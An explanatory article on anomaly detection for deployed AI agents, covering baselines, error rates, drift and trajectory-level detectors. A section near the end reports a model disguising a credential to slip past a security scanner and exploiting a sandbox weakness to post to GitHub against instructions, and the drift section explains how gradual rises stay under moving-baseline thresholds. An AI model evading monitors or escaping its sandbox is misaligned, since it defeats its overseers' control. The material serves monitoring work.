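# Anomaly detection for deployed AI systems: baselines, false positives and false negatives

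## What does an anomaly detector for an AI system do?

An anomaly detector is a program that learns a baseline of how a system normally behaves and raises an alert when the system departs too far from it. Computer security researchers have built such programs since the late 1980s, at first to catch intruders. Companies now run them on AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment system.

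A customer-support agent that normally reads about 20 customer records an hour might suddenly read 2,000 in one hour. The database logs each read with the account, time, table and number of rows. The detector totals the reads for the hour and compares the total with the agent's own history. Salesforce Ben, a trade site for users of the Salesforce customer database, describes a common rule that uses the past 14 to 30 days of data and flags a value above twice the median, or above the mean plus three standard deviations. If this agent's hourly counts have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, the second version flags any count above 35, so it would flag even an hour with 36 reads. The count of 2,000 is 396 standard deviations above the mean, so almost any rule would catch it.

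Commercial detectors usually combine several measurements into one score. Salesforce's *ApiAnomalyEvent*, a record created when an account uses the company's programming interface in an unusual way, carries a score from 0 to 1. A high score means that current activity differs from that user's typical activity. The documentation gives the example of a user who typically downloads 10 accounts and then downloads 1,000. The record also lists how much each feature contributed to the alert. In a sample record, the row count (1,937,568) contributed 95%, while the network, the day of the week and the browser contributed less than 2% each, so a reviewer can see that volume triggered the alert. Salesforce designed the event for user accounts, but an agent working through such an account would produce the same kind of activity data.

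A score becomes an alert only when it passes the threshold that the vendor or operator has chosen. The alert then goes to triage, a first review that ends in a decision to dismiss it, investigate it or stop the agent. Salesforce Ben gives three possible causes of a spike in volume: someone is stealing data, an automated loop failed to terminate, or someone is using a stolen access token. A manager could also have asked the agent to check every customer's address before a mailing. The count for the hour could be 2,000 in all four cases, so the reviewer has to look at the task the agent received and where the records went afterwards to tell them apart.

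### Four ways of catching bad behaviour

Instead of comparing behaviour with a baseline, a program can search the log for known bad patterns, which security engineers call signatures. For an agent, a signature might be a phrase from earlier prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent will read). Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, point out a weakness of this method, which is that an attack has to exist before anyone can write its signature. A classifier that learns from labelled attacks is more flexible but shares some of this weakness.

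An operator can also write rules, such as raising an alert if the support agent opens a payroll file or if five logins fail within half an hour. These rules need no record of past behavior, and a reviewer can understand the alert at once, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to write down.

Jain (2017), in slides for a university course on network security, lists signatures, rules and anomaly detection as detection methods. Language models have since made it practical to also have a model check an agent's trajectory (the ordered record of its messages, tool calls, results and any written reasoning) for problems. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, describes two such systems: SentinelAgent, which uses a language model to oversee groups of agents, and TrajAD, which uses a model trained specifically to check trajectories. A model that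 reads the text can detect a refund going to the wrong person even when the number of refunds is normal. But every check requires a model call. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that the AI company Anthropic's real-time classifiers for model outputs at one point added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut that to about 1% by running a light check on everything and reserving the expensive analysis for the small share that looked risky.

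A baseline requires no list of attacks and no prediction of how an agent will go wrong. Srikumar and Nguyen defend monitoring in general on this ground. They argue that hard constraints (limits that code or permissions enforce regardless of the anomaly score) are not enough, because someone has to predict a failure before writing a constraint against it. However, a departure from the baseline is evidence only that the behavior is unusual.

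Working products combine these methods. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, which monitors sign-ins to company accounts, now determines a baseline for each agent's normal activity. Two of its agent detections use that baseline. One flags an agent that targets resources it does not usually access, and the other flags an agent that signs in far more often than usual. Another detection is a rule that flags failed attempts to reach a resource the agent is not authorised to use, and others look for activity that fits known attack patterns. An agent can also be flagged for signing in on behalf of a user whose own account looks risky. Microsoft combines all of these into one risk level (high, medium or low), so an agent can be on the "risky agents" list without having done anything unusual. A policy can automatically block agents at the high level.

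### Unusual and harmful are different properties

Gates and Taylor define anomalous activity as activity that deviates too much from the baseline, where the user decides what "too much" means, for example two standard deviations. They decline to define malicious activity in general, because it depends on the site. A military site may forbid peer-to-peer file sharing and treat any instance of it as malicious, while the same traffic may be normal on a university network. Because malice is judged under a site's policy rather than measured against the baseline, activity can be anomalous, malicious, both or neither.

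| | Usual for this agent | Unusual for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | The support agent reads 20 records in an hour and answers the customers' questions. | The agent reads 2,000 records because a manager asked it to check every address. |
| **Harmful** | The agent reads 20 records and issues one ordinary-looking refund, to an attacker's bank account. | The agent reads 2,000 records and copies them to an outside server. |

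A detector that measured strangeness perfectly would raise an alert on everything in the right-hand column and nothing in the left, but it would still be wrong in two of the four cells. The address check would be a false positive, which is an alert on harmless behaviour, and the refund would be a false negative, which is a harmful case without an alert.

The refund is the more worrying of the two, and agents are prone to it. *TraceAegis* (2025), which presents an anomaly detector for agents, identifies two main sources of trouble, the user's prompt and the responses of the tools that the agent calls. A falsified tool response can change the account number in a payment without changing which tools the agent uses or how often. Zavrak measured how much this matters on recorded sessions in which attackers had manipulated tool inputs, tool outputs or both. Classifiers that received only metadata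 (the tool's name, the length of its response and a numerical fingerprint of its arguments) reached an AUROC of about 0.64. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Including the text of the arguments and responses raised the AUROC above 0.89.

The size of that gap should be treated with caution because the attacked sessions all came from one AI model and the harmless ones from eight, so a classifier could have told them apart partly by that model's style. Zavrak's classifiers also learned from labelled attacks, so they are not pure baseline detectors. But if the harm is in the content and a detector of either kind receives only counts and names, no threshold will let it detect the harm.

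The address check also makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. Microsoft offers reviewers two ways to close a harmless alert. Reviewers choose "Confirm safe" for a false positive, when they want the system to avoid flagging similar activity. They choose "Dismiss risk" for, among other things, what Microsoft calls a benign true positive, where the agent did behave unusually but no harm followed, and the reviewer wants similar activity flagged in future. By the definition above, both are false positives because the behaviour was harmless. A vendor that counts only the first kind will publish a lower false positive rate than one that counts both, even with the same detector and the same alerts.

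### Counting the errors

Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions, where a session is one run of an agent on one task, and later learns that 100 were harmful. The numbers below are invented results for one detector at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful, alert | Harmful, no alert | Harmless, alert | Harmless, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |
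| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 9 | 891 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that are harmful, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector catches 80 of the 100 harmful sessions, so its recall is 80% and its false negative rate is 20%. These two rates always add up to 100%. The detector also raises an alert on 45 of the 900 harmless sessions, a false positive rate of 5%. Precision is the share of alerts raised on harmful sessions, here 80 out of 125, or 64%.

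People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that the detector flags, while precision is the share of alerts that are correct. A false positive rate of 5% therefore does not mean that 5% of alerts are false; in this example, 36% are. Because alerts include both harmful and harmless sessions, precision depends on the base rate, and the 10% used here is high. When harm is rarer, the same detector has lower precision.

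Lower the threshold to 0.5 and the detector misses only 5 harmful sessions, but reviewers now have 180 false alerts to read. Raise it to 0.9 and the false alerts shrink to 9, while half of the harmful sessions go by without one. This is no accident of the invented numbers. Write *s* for a session's score and *t* for the threshold:

- false positive rate = P(*s* > *t* | harmless)
- false negative rate = P(*s* ≤ *t* | harmful)

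As *t* rises, the first probability never increases and the second never decreases. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US standards agency NIST, states that nobody can eliminate both errors and that reducing one usually increases the other. According to the guide, many organisations choose to reduce false negatives, which takes more of their analysts' time because there are more false positives to check.

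Microsoft made that choice for one of its detections, which looks for unusual features in tokens, the digital passes that a system issues after a login. In an earlier version of the documentation, Microsoft explained that it had tuned the detection to be noisier than others at the same risk level, to catch replayed tokens that might otherwise go unnoticed. In a later version, Microsoft reports that improvements have reduced the noise, though false positives are still more likely than usual. A vendor can reduce noise by raising the threshold, but this increases false negatives. It can also give the detector better evidence, as Zavrak did by adding the text of tool calls, which can reduce both kinds of error. Because either change can reduce the number of alerts, a drop in alerts is not enough to tell which one the vendor made.

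In a live deployment, nobody has the full table of true and false positives and negatives. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) separates the true state of each computer at a given time, *S*(*t*), from the defender's observation of it, *O*(*t*). The operator has only *O*(*t*). Reviewers who check every alert can calculate precision but not recall, because the missed sessions are unmarked among those that raised no alert. Finding them requires planted test cases or a search through those sessions.

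A rate also needs a unit. Gates and Taylor discuss a network detector with a reported detection rate of 99% and false alarm rate of 4%, but they could not tell whether the 4% referred to packets, sessions or something else. Rates for agents can be ambiguous in the same way, because one session may contain hundreds of actions and a detector may score each of them.

### From users to agents

The idea goes back to Dorothy Denning, who published a model for detecting intrusions on a single computer in 1987. She assumed that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using it abnormally. Her model used audit records to build statistical profiles of how users and the system were expected to behave, and treated departures from those profiles as possible violations. Gates and Taylor think her assumption may have been right for a single machine in 1987 but was wrong for the highly variable networks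 that came later. They also object that researchers had assumed the converse without stating it, that abnormal activity is probably an attack.

In the 1990s researchers extended the method from people to programs. In *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji recorded the short sequences of requests that common Unix programs make to the operating system, and found that these sequences separated normal from abnormal operation well. Security companies later sold the approach as behaviour analytics, with a baseline for each employee. Microsoft now reports on risky software accounts and risky agents in the same service.

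An employee works roughly regular hours and uses a familiar set of applications, and a conventional program repeats itself. AI agents fit neither pattern well. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, written by a security executive at Exabeam, a vendor in this market, notes that an agent may legitimately work at 3 a.m. and may call dozens of services within seconds during a single task. Signals that are useful for monitoring people are nearly worthless for agents, so a detector has to compare each agent's behavior with what is normal for that agent.

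Detection is harder still when a system runs as many copies. If a company runs 100 copies of the support agent and each reads 20 records an hour, together they read 2,000, which was the alarming figure in the opening case, yet each copy is within its own baseline. If a poisoned document then reaches all of them and each leaks one record an hour, a detector that scores the copies separately has very little evidence of the leak. Only a baseline for the whole group could reveal the change, and only if it includes where the data went.

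Speed also makes a late alert more harmful. Detection delay is the time, or the number of actions, between the start of harmful behaviour and the alert. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. The support agent at its new pace would read 4,000 records in that time. They also cite figures showing that the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Yet many detectors still work after the fact. Zavrak's needs the complete session before it can produce a score, and Microsoft lists all its agent detections as offline, meaning the service calculates them later, not during the sign-in.

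## How is a baseline of normal behaviour built and kept up to date?

The detector needed a record of the support agent's usual hourly activity to identify 2,000 reads as unusual. Building this baseline means choosing which events to log, which numbers to compute from them, whose behaviour to compare against, how much history to collect, which statistical model to fit and where to put the threshold. Normal behaviour changes over time, so somebody also has to decide how quickly to update the baseline.

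### From logs to features

The log has to connect each action with both the agent that took it and the person the agent was working for. Without this information, analysts cannot tell a busy employee from a hijacked agent. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a published summary of a March 2026 talk by Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang of Salesforce, describes this problem on Agentforce, the platform where the company's customers build and run agents. The early engineering logs recorded what had happened but not which user or agent had caused it.

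A program then turns the log into features, which are numbers or categories that a model can compare. For the support agent they might be:

| Feature | How to compute it | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Call rate | Tool calls per hour | A loop that failed to stop, or bulk copying |
| Tools used | Share of calls that go to each tool | Work outside the agent's job |
| Data touched | Share of the customer table read, and fields read for the first time | Theft, or a new assignment |
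| Destinations | Addresses and accounts that receive data or money, and whether each is new | A leak or a redirected payment |
| Order of calls | How often one tool follows another | A skipped check |

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common set of such features, including events per minute, the number of distinct tools, cost per task and how concentrated payments are among recipients. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, and is not itself a standard. The April 2026 version expires on 17 October 2026.

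Sharif's worked example is an online shop's agent that normally produces 8 events a minute and makes 95% of its payments through the processor Stripe, typically for about $40. Hidden instructions then make it attempt repeated $5,000 payments through another service to a recipient it has never paid, and its event rate rises to 30 a minute. This is easy to detect because the payment route, the recipient, the event rate and the share of events that are payments all change at once. A single $40 payment through Stripe to that recipient would be unusual only in who was paid.

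Some features measure the wrong thing. The Salesforce team expected data thieves to write complicated database queries, so it built a score for query complexity. But agents on the platform write their own queries, and the score mostly reflected how a customer had designed the agent. The team dropped the score and got better results from counting how often an agent ran and accessed sensitive data.

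Privacy also limits which features a detector can use. Salesforce does not let its detector read prompts, because they are customer data, so its features describe only what agents do. NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection*, the documentation for a system that runs agents, describes a milder restriction. Its detector stores each file path as a hash, a scrambled code that stands in for the path, so it can notice a path that the agent has never used without keeping a readable list of files. Zavrak concedes that a company that cannot inspect content at all may have to rely on the much weaker metadata detector. In one test run, even Zavrak's content-based detector caught only 37% of the 57 sessions in which an attacker had altered only the tools' inputs, possibly because one changed file path looks much like ordinary variation.

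### Whose behaviour to compare with

Suppose the support agent reads 60 records in an hour. That is high compared with its own mean of 20. If the company has just recalled a product and every other support agent is also reading about 60, then 60 is normal for the group. It may also be normal for the manager who started the session, who often asks for bulk checks. But if the task was to look up one customer's refund, 60 is unusual regardless of the other comparisons.

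Comparing an agent's behaviour with past sessions of the same task is often the most precise comparison, provided the log records the assignment. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* lists what a reviewer may need: what someone asked the agent to do, whose permissions it used and how the action fitted the assignment. Limiting the comparison to one task also leaves less history to learn from, because an agent with thousands of past sessions may have done that task only three times.

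Rittinghouse and Huang's model scores each session against three baselines, one each for the user, the agent and the customer organisation. A departure from all three is less likely to be due to chance than a departure from one. But the baselines are not independent, since a new quarterly report that every employee has to prepare would shift all three together.

Comparing agents with their peers can also be exploited, since an agent in a permissive group can do more before it stands out. Sharif's draft requires a recognised authority to sign each agent's membership of a peer group, so that an agent cannot simply claim to belong to the most permissive one.

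### The learning period, and agents with no history

Recommended learning periods range from a day to a month. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, suggests collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent. The Salesforce speakers expect about 14 days of extra noise from a new agent. NabaOS uses 24 hours by default, on the reasoning that most agent use follows a daily pattern.

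One day of data shows the daily pattern but contains only one example of each hour, too few to estimate how much activity at 9 a.m. varies from day to day. Two weeks include only two weekends and usually no end of quarter. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* lists both weekends and quarter-ends as regular causes of harmless changes in volume. A detector with a two-week baseline will probably flag the change at the first quarter-end.

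NabaOS records activity during its learning period but raises no alerts, which saves reviewers work but leaves the agent without anomaly detection on its first day. Salesforce's speakers prefer to keep the alerts and tell analysts that they come from a new agent, because analysts who encounter the noise without warning lose trust in the model. Sharif proposes letting an agent that moves to a new environment bring its earlier baseline, signed by the party that computed it. Salesforce's sample code handles accounts with too few days of history separately, rather than computing a score from an unreliable mean.

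Some agents don't run long enough to finish a learning period. A software company's security chief told Help Net Security about AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. In such cases, the security team may see the network traffic but struggle to tell which agent produced it. An agent that exists for one job has no usable history of its own, so its baseline has to come from its peers or from earlier agents on the same task.

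### Five baseline models

The simplest model describes each feature by its mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and scores a new value *x* by its distance from the mean:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

This z-score suits a single count with a stable average. Salesforce demonstrates it on a fictitious employee who takes data before joining a competitor. Her account normally processes 99 rows a day, with a standard deviation of 36.44. One day in March it processes 4,151, which gives a z-score of about 111. Salesforce's sample code sets the score to 0 when the standard deviation is 0, to avoid dividing by zero. Programs are more likely than people to behave identically every day, and an agent that had processed exactly 20 rows every day would score 0 on the day it processed 2,000.

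When the average itself moves, an exponentially weighted average can follow it. The new baseline *b* is a blend of the old baseline and the latest value *x*:

*b*(today) = (1 − *w*) × *b*(yesterday) + *w* × *x*(today)

The weight *w* sets how quickly the baseline adapts to new data. At 0.05, each day's value makes up 5% of the new baseline, and its influence fades by 5% a day after that. An operator might use this weight for the call rate of an agent whose workload grows with the business.

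Neither model considers the order of actions. A transition-probability model does, by counting how often one kind of step follows another:

P(*b* after *a*) = (number of times *b* followed *a*) / (number of times anything followed *a*)

Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, computed these probabilities from 347 task records of one agent system, after classifying every step as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. After an executing step, the agent executed again 68% of the time and verified only 2.1% of the time. To score a session, a detector can multiply the probabilities of its steps or, more conveniently, average their negative logarithms, in which case more surprising sequences score higher. With Deng's figures, the average is 0.8 for explore–explore–execute–execute and 3.1 for execute–verify–verify–explore.

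In the second sequence, an agent checks its work twice. Deng found 20 tasks in which the agent executed and then verified, and all 20 succeeded, so one of the rarest transitions in this system was associated with success. Deng was looking for the causes of failed tasks and did not test the matrix as an anomaly detector.

Longer patterns would capture more of the order of steps, but they need far more data. Four kinds of step make 16 possible pairs, 64 triples and 1,024 sequences of five. Deng estimates that one user running about ten tasks a day would need roughly a year to collect enough data to analyse sequences of four, and could never collect enough for sequences of five. The methods that read a whole trajectory, covered in the next section, are meant to avoid this problem.

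Many features at once call for a measure of whether their combination is unusual. The Mahalanobis distance *D* extends the z-score to a list of features **x** with means **μ**, using a matrix Σ that records how the features vary together:

*D*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)

Suppose the support agent reads an average of 20 records an hour, with a standard deviation of 5, and sends an average of 10 replies, with a standard deviation of 2. The two counts have a correlation of 0.9. In a busy hour it reads 30 records and sends 14 replies. Both counts are two standard deviations above their means, and *D* is about 2.1. In another hour it reads 30 records but sends only 6 replies. Each count is still two standard deviations from its mean, so neither would cross a limit of three, but *D* is about 8.9. The agent is reading more while answering less, as it might if it were copying records.

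An isolation forest reaches a similar result without using means or correlations. It repeatedly cuts the data at random points until each session stands alone, and does this many times over. Unusual sessions need fewer cuts. The score is 2^(−*h*/*c*), where *h* is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the session and *c* is the average expected for a data set of that size, so a score near 1 means the session needed very few cuts. The method suits features whose normal values form several clusters, such as those of an agent that does small jobs by day and large ones at night.

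A simple model can be a better choice than a complex one if its alerts are easier to explain. Rittinghouse and Huang's team chose a simple distance-based method, even though a complex one might have been more accurate, because a second AI model has to explain each alert to an investigator in plain English.

### Setting the threshold

A limit of three standard deviations is a convention. If hourly counts followed a normal distribution, about one hour in 740 would exceed it by chance, or roughly one false positive a month for each agent. Real counts often have more extreme values than that distribution predicts, so an operator may do better to set the limit at a high percentile of the scores from the learning period, such as the 99.9th. The Salesforce speakers describe adjusting the detection logic until it produces the number of alerts they want. This sets the reviewers' workload but does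 not measure recall.

Operators can correct a bad guess about what is abnormal by checking it against outcomes. Deng built a program called Governor that watches for patterns associated with failure and sends the agent a corrective message. One of its rules treated long sessions as a warning sign, but tasks of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, against 92.5% overall, so Deng switched the rule off. Operators of a security detector can rarely make this check, because harmful sessions, unlike failed tasks, are often hard to recognise.

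### Drift

Suppose an agent makes 120 calls an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and a detector alerts when the day's average rate is at least 90 calls an hour above the baseline. The agent's rate then rises by 2 calls an hour each day.

With a moving baseline of weight 0.05, each day adds 2 to the gap between the rate and the baseline, and the update removes 5% of the gap. The gap therefore levels off at about 40 calls an hour, where 5% of it equals 2, and this is too small to trigger an alert. After a year the agent makes 850 calls an hour, seven times its original rate, against a baseline of about 810. With a baseline frozen at 120, the gap reaches 90 on day 45 and the detector alerts.

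The frozen baseline produces false positives when the change is legitimate. Suppose the company upgrades the agent and its rate doubles to 240. The rate is now 120 above the baseline, so the detector alerts every day until somebody resets it. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day. With the moving baseline, the detector alerts for six days and then treats the new rate as normal.

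| Baseline | Rate rises by 2 each day | Upgrade doubles the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 120 | Alerts from day 45 | Alerts every day |
| Moving, daily weight 0.05 | Settles 40 behind, never alerts | Alerts for 6 days |
| Average of the last 90 days | Settles 91 behind, alerts from day 81 | Alerts for 23 days |

Individual hours scatter around these averages, so a detector that scored single hours would raise a few extra alerts under all three.

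When the number of calls rises by a constant amount each day, its gap from the baseline settles at the daily rise divided by the weight. With a threshold of 90 calls and a weight of 0.05, a constant rise of less than 4.5 calls a day (90 × 0.05) never triggers an alert. A larger weight raises that limit, which lets an attacker increase the rate faster without being detected. It also shortens the run of alerts after a sudden change, which is useful after an upgrade but dangerous after a theft. If an attacker had doubled the rate, the alerts would have stopped after six days even if nobody had investigated.

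AWS recommends matching how quickly the baseline updates to the agent, with weekly rolling windows for an agent under active development and monthly or longer ones for a stable agent. Sharif's draft requires two baselines, with recommended windows of 24 hours and 90 days, and treats a significant gap between them as a warning. In the example, the short baseline would follow the agent almost exactly while the long one trailed by about 90 calls, so comparing them could reveal a rise that the short baseline had already adjusted to. The draft does not define "significant", so the operator still has to choose a threshold, and a slower rise would stay below that threshold too.

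### Misbehaviour inside the baseline

Harmful activity may already be present while the detector is learning. Suppose an agent normally exports about 100 records a day, with a standard deviation of 10, but a thief uses it to export 1,000 on two of the 14 learning days. A limit set at the mean plus three standard deviations would be 130 without the theft but is roughly 1,200 with it, so the thief could keep exporting 1,000 records a day without raising an alert. The median is still about 100, so a rule that flags anything above twice the median, such as the one Salesforce Ben describes, would catch the next theft.

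The median helps only while most days are free of misbehaviour. If the agent has misbehaved since its first session, its history contains no good behaviour to compare against, and the operator needs an outside reference. Sharif proposes comparing the agent with a group of its peers, because an attacker who shifts one agent's baseline does not shift the others'. This comparison is weaker evidence when the peers share the agent's model, prompt and documents, because the same fault can affect all of them. Sharif accepts that this kind of detection cannot catch malicious behaviour that always stays within the baseline, and also recommends checking models and software components before deployment.

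Another option is to build the baseline from a supervised test run. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposed framework for overseeing agents, builds its baseline during a validation stage that the agent must pass. An attacker who arrives after the test run can't influence the baseline it produced, but the test may resemble real work so poorly that ordinary customers look like anomalies.

### A new model, prompt or tool

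When an operator changes an agent's prompt or gives it a new tool, the old baseline no longer describes the agent's normal behaviour. Salesforce recommends resetting the baseline when a user's role changes, and the same reasoning applies to agents. Under Sharif's draft, the operator records every change of code, software component or model version as a signed event, and a sudden shift in behaviour that doesn't follow such an event raises a warning. This separates planned changes from unexplained ones, but it could also lead a reviewer to mistake an attack that starts just after an upgrade for an effect of the upgrade.

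Even careful collection can mix two versions of an agent. Deng froze the system prompt for the eight days that supplied the 347 records, but on the fifth day switched on Governor, which could send the agent corrective messages. 246 of the records were collected with Governor on, so the transition probabilities combine the agent's behaviour with and without it.

Changing the underlying model can alter an agent's normal behaviour as much as changing the prompt. In 2,000 public records of a coding agent, Deng found that the largest of three Llama models spent 26.1% of its steps on verification and the two smaller ones 17.0%, though only 40 records came from the largest. After a new model version, *Recursive Governance* requires the operator to suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and the stored recent activity, build a new baseline through a validation run, and reinstate the agent only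 if it passes. This is safe but expensive for a company that depends on the agent, and it works only if the company knows the model has changed.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers of hosted models can update the model, its safety policies or the servers behind it without changing the address or version that customers use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

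An operator can look for hidden changes by sending the same fixed set of requests at regular intervals. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple statistic for this, the share of requests whose outcome differs between one version and the next:

*D* = P(outcome before ≠ outcome after)

An outcome is a category such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If 60 of 500 requests change category, *D* is 12%. Some of that change is ordinary randomness. In tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that a single model version gave conflicting answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. The operator therefore needs to run the set more than once before any change to learn how much disagreement is normal. *D* also misses changes in an answer's content when the category stays the same, so a refund to the wrong account would still count as "authorise action".

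### Are agents easier to baseline than people?

Rittinghouse and Huang argue that an agent's logic is more constrained than a person's habits, at least when the agent is built for one purpose. They report that, as a result, baselines for an agent within its organisation produce substantially fewer false positives than baselines for users alone. Their experience is unusually broad, with more than 12,000 agents active on the platform each day, but the summary of their talk includes no false positive rates.

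In controlled experiments for *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model. Yagubyan scored the similarity of two runs by counting the edits needed to turn one list of tools into the other, dividing by the length of the longer list and subtracting the result from 1. The average similarity was 0.87, so the agents mostly used the same tools in the same order. But the arguments they gave those tools, such as search terms and dates, overlapped by only 0.69 on the same scale of 0 to 1. This overlap was 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for clear ones.

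*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found that agents searching a fixed set of documents to answer questions could take different actions when given the same question. Across 8,000 runs of four models, ten runs of the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. On a set of coding tasks, average trajectory length differed about eightfold between models. Variation can also be sensible. In an example from *TraceAegis*, a medical agent helping a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may consult either orthopaedics or psychiatry first.

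Both experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced, and tools much simpler than a company's real systems. They show how much agents vary, but neither measured people, so they don't show whether humans vary more. They do suggest the answer depends on the feature. Hourly totals combine many sessions, so differences between individual runs partly cancel out, and a narrow agent may well have steadier totals than an employee. A baseline for each step is harder to build, especially when users give the agent vague instructions.

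Yagubyan's agents were most consistent in their choice of tools and least consistent in their arguments, while the attacks that Zavrak studied mainly changed arguments and responses. Tool choice is therefore the easiest behaviour to baseline, but those attacks mostly did not change it. Yagubyan found that variation in arguments had no significant effect on whether a task succeeded, but those runs contained no attackers.

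Security professionals are divided too, according to a November 2026 survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural detection and so benefits from interest in the subject. IT Brew reports that 43.6% of the 525 cybersecurity professionals surveyed, all at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. Help Net Security reports that nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining such baselines, while about two in five called theirs very or extremely effective.

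About 72% also said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. That appears to support the Salesforce view, but the category includes service accounts that run the same backup every night, which are much easier to predict than an agent. The answer also fits poorly with the baselines respondents reported, since around 76% said they kept them for user sign-ins but only about half did for each of AI agents, service accounts and software integrations. These are self-assessments, and a team without a baseline has little basis for judging how well it would detect unusual behaviour.

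Abnormal AI's field security chief, Patricia Titus, told IT Brew that many companies lack a good inventory of the agents they run, and that current detection tools focus mostly on human behaviour. She advises companies to find all their agents first and give each one an owner responsible for defining what is normal for it.

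## How do detectors judge a whole sequence of actions?

An AI support agent reads customer records, saves files and sends emails all day. If it saves 50 customers' records to a file and emails the file to a stranger, each step is still a routine type of action. A detector that scores each action separately cannot connect the email with the records it contains.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a session in which an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, was asked to solve a problem and tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A security scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then changed the form of its next attempt so that the scanner would not recognise the credential, and said so both to the user and in its written reasoning. The scanner did not flag the new attempt,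 but anyone who had read the block, the explanation and the new attempt in order would have understood what was happening.

Persistence also shows only over many steps. In another session, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but its benchmark's instructions called for a post on the public code site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead. One failed command is ordinary in software work, so a detector has to track how many commands have failed and what the model was trying to do with them.

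The simplest form of memory is a running total. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses a classical method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which in its basic form is:

*S*(now) = max(0, *S*(before) + *x* − *k*)

Here *x* is how surprising the latest step was, and *k* is an allowance set a little above the average for ordinary steps, so that those steps pull the total back towards zero. Suppose ordinary steps average 1, *k* is 1.5 and the detector alerts when the total reaches 5. If a run of steps each score 2, the total rises by 0.5 per step and the detector alerts on the tenth. A rule that flagged single steps above 4 would not have flagged any of these steps.

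Adding up separate scores for each action ignores the order of the actions, though. If an agent should check a customer's identity before paying a refund but pays first and checks afterwards, the total is the same as if it had followed the correct order. To catch the mistake, a detector has to compare the order of the actions with the usual order.

### Learning the order of a workflow

Counting long sequences directly takes more data than most agents produce. *TraceAegis* avoids this problem by cutting sessions into short units that recur. It uses the log of tool calls, which records each tool's input, output and place in the order. It doesn't need the agent's prompt or reasoning.

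One of its test agents sends patients to clinic departments. The agent looks up symptom keywords, calls a tool that recommends departments, and fetches a checklist from each department. The program uses past harmless sessions to assign every tool a level. The keyword lookup always comes first, so it goes on level 1, and the recommendation goes on level 2. The departments' checklists can come in any order, so they share level 3. The program then splits each session into paths down the levels. A session that fetches the orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists becomes two units, keywords–recommendation–orthopaedics and keywords–recommendation–psychiatry. These units are the same whichever department came first, so a harmless change of order doesn't look new.

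A language model next writes a rule for each unit, linking the conditions to the action that followed. If one session sent a patient with knee pain to orthopaedics and another sent a patient with arm pain there, a single rule covers both symptoms. The program first checks whether every unit in a new session has appeared before, and raises an alert if one has not. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares the new conditions with the rule. If the agent sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry, the session would pass the first check because its steps came in a familiar order, but the second check would catch the mismatch between symptom and department.

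The researchers, from the National University of Singapore and Ant Group, tested this on the clinic agent and on a simulated purchasing agent, with 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal sessions for each. Half of the abnormal sessions were malicious and followed an unfamiliar path. The other half followed a familiar path with the wrong content. As a comparison, the researchers asked the same language models to judge the sessions without the units and rules. For the purchasing agent, three of the five models gave these results:

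| Language model | Recall alone | Recall with TraceAegis | Precision alone | Precision with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 93% | 95% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 93% | 96% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 35% | 71% | 98% | 77% |

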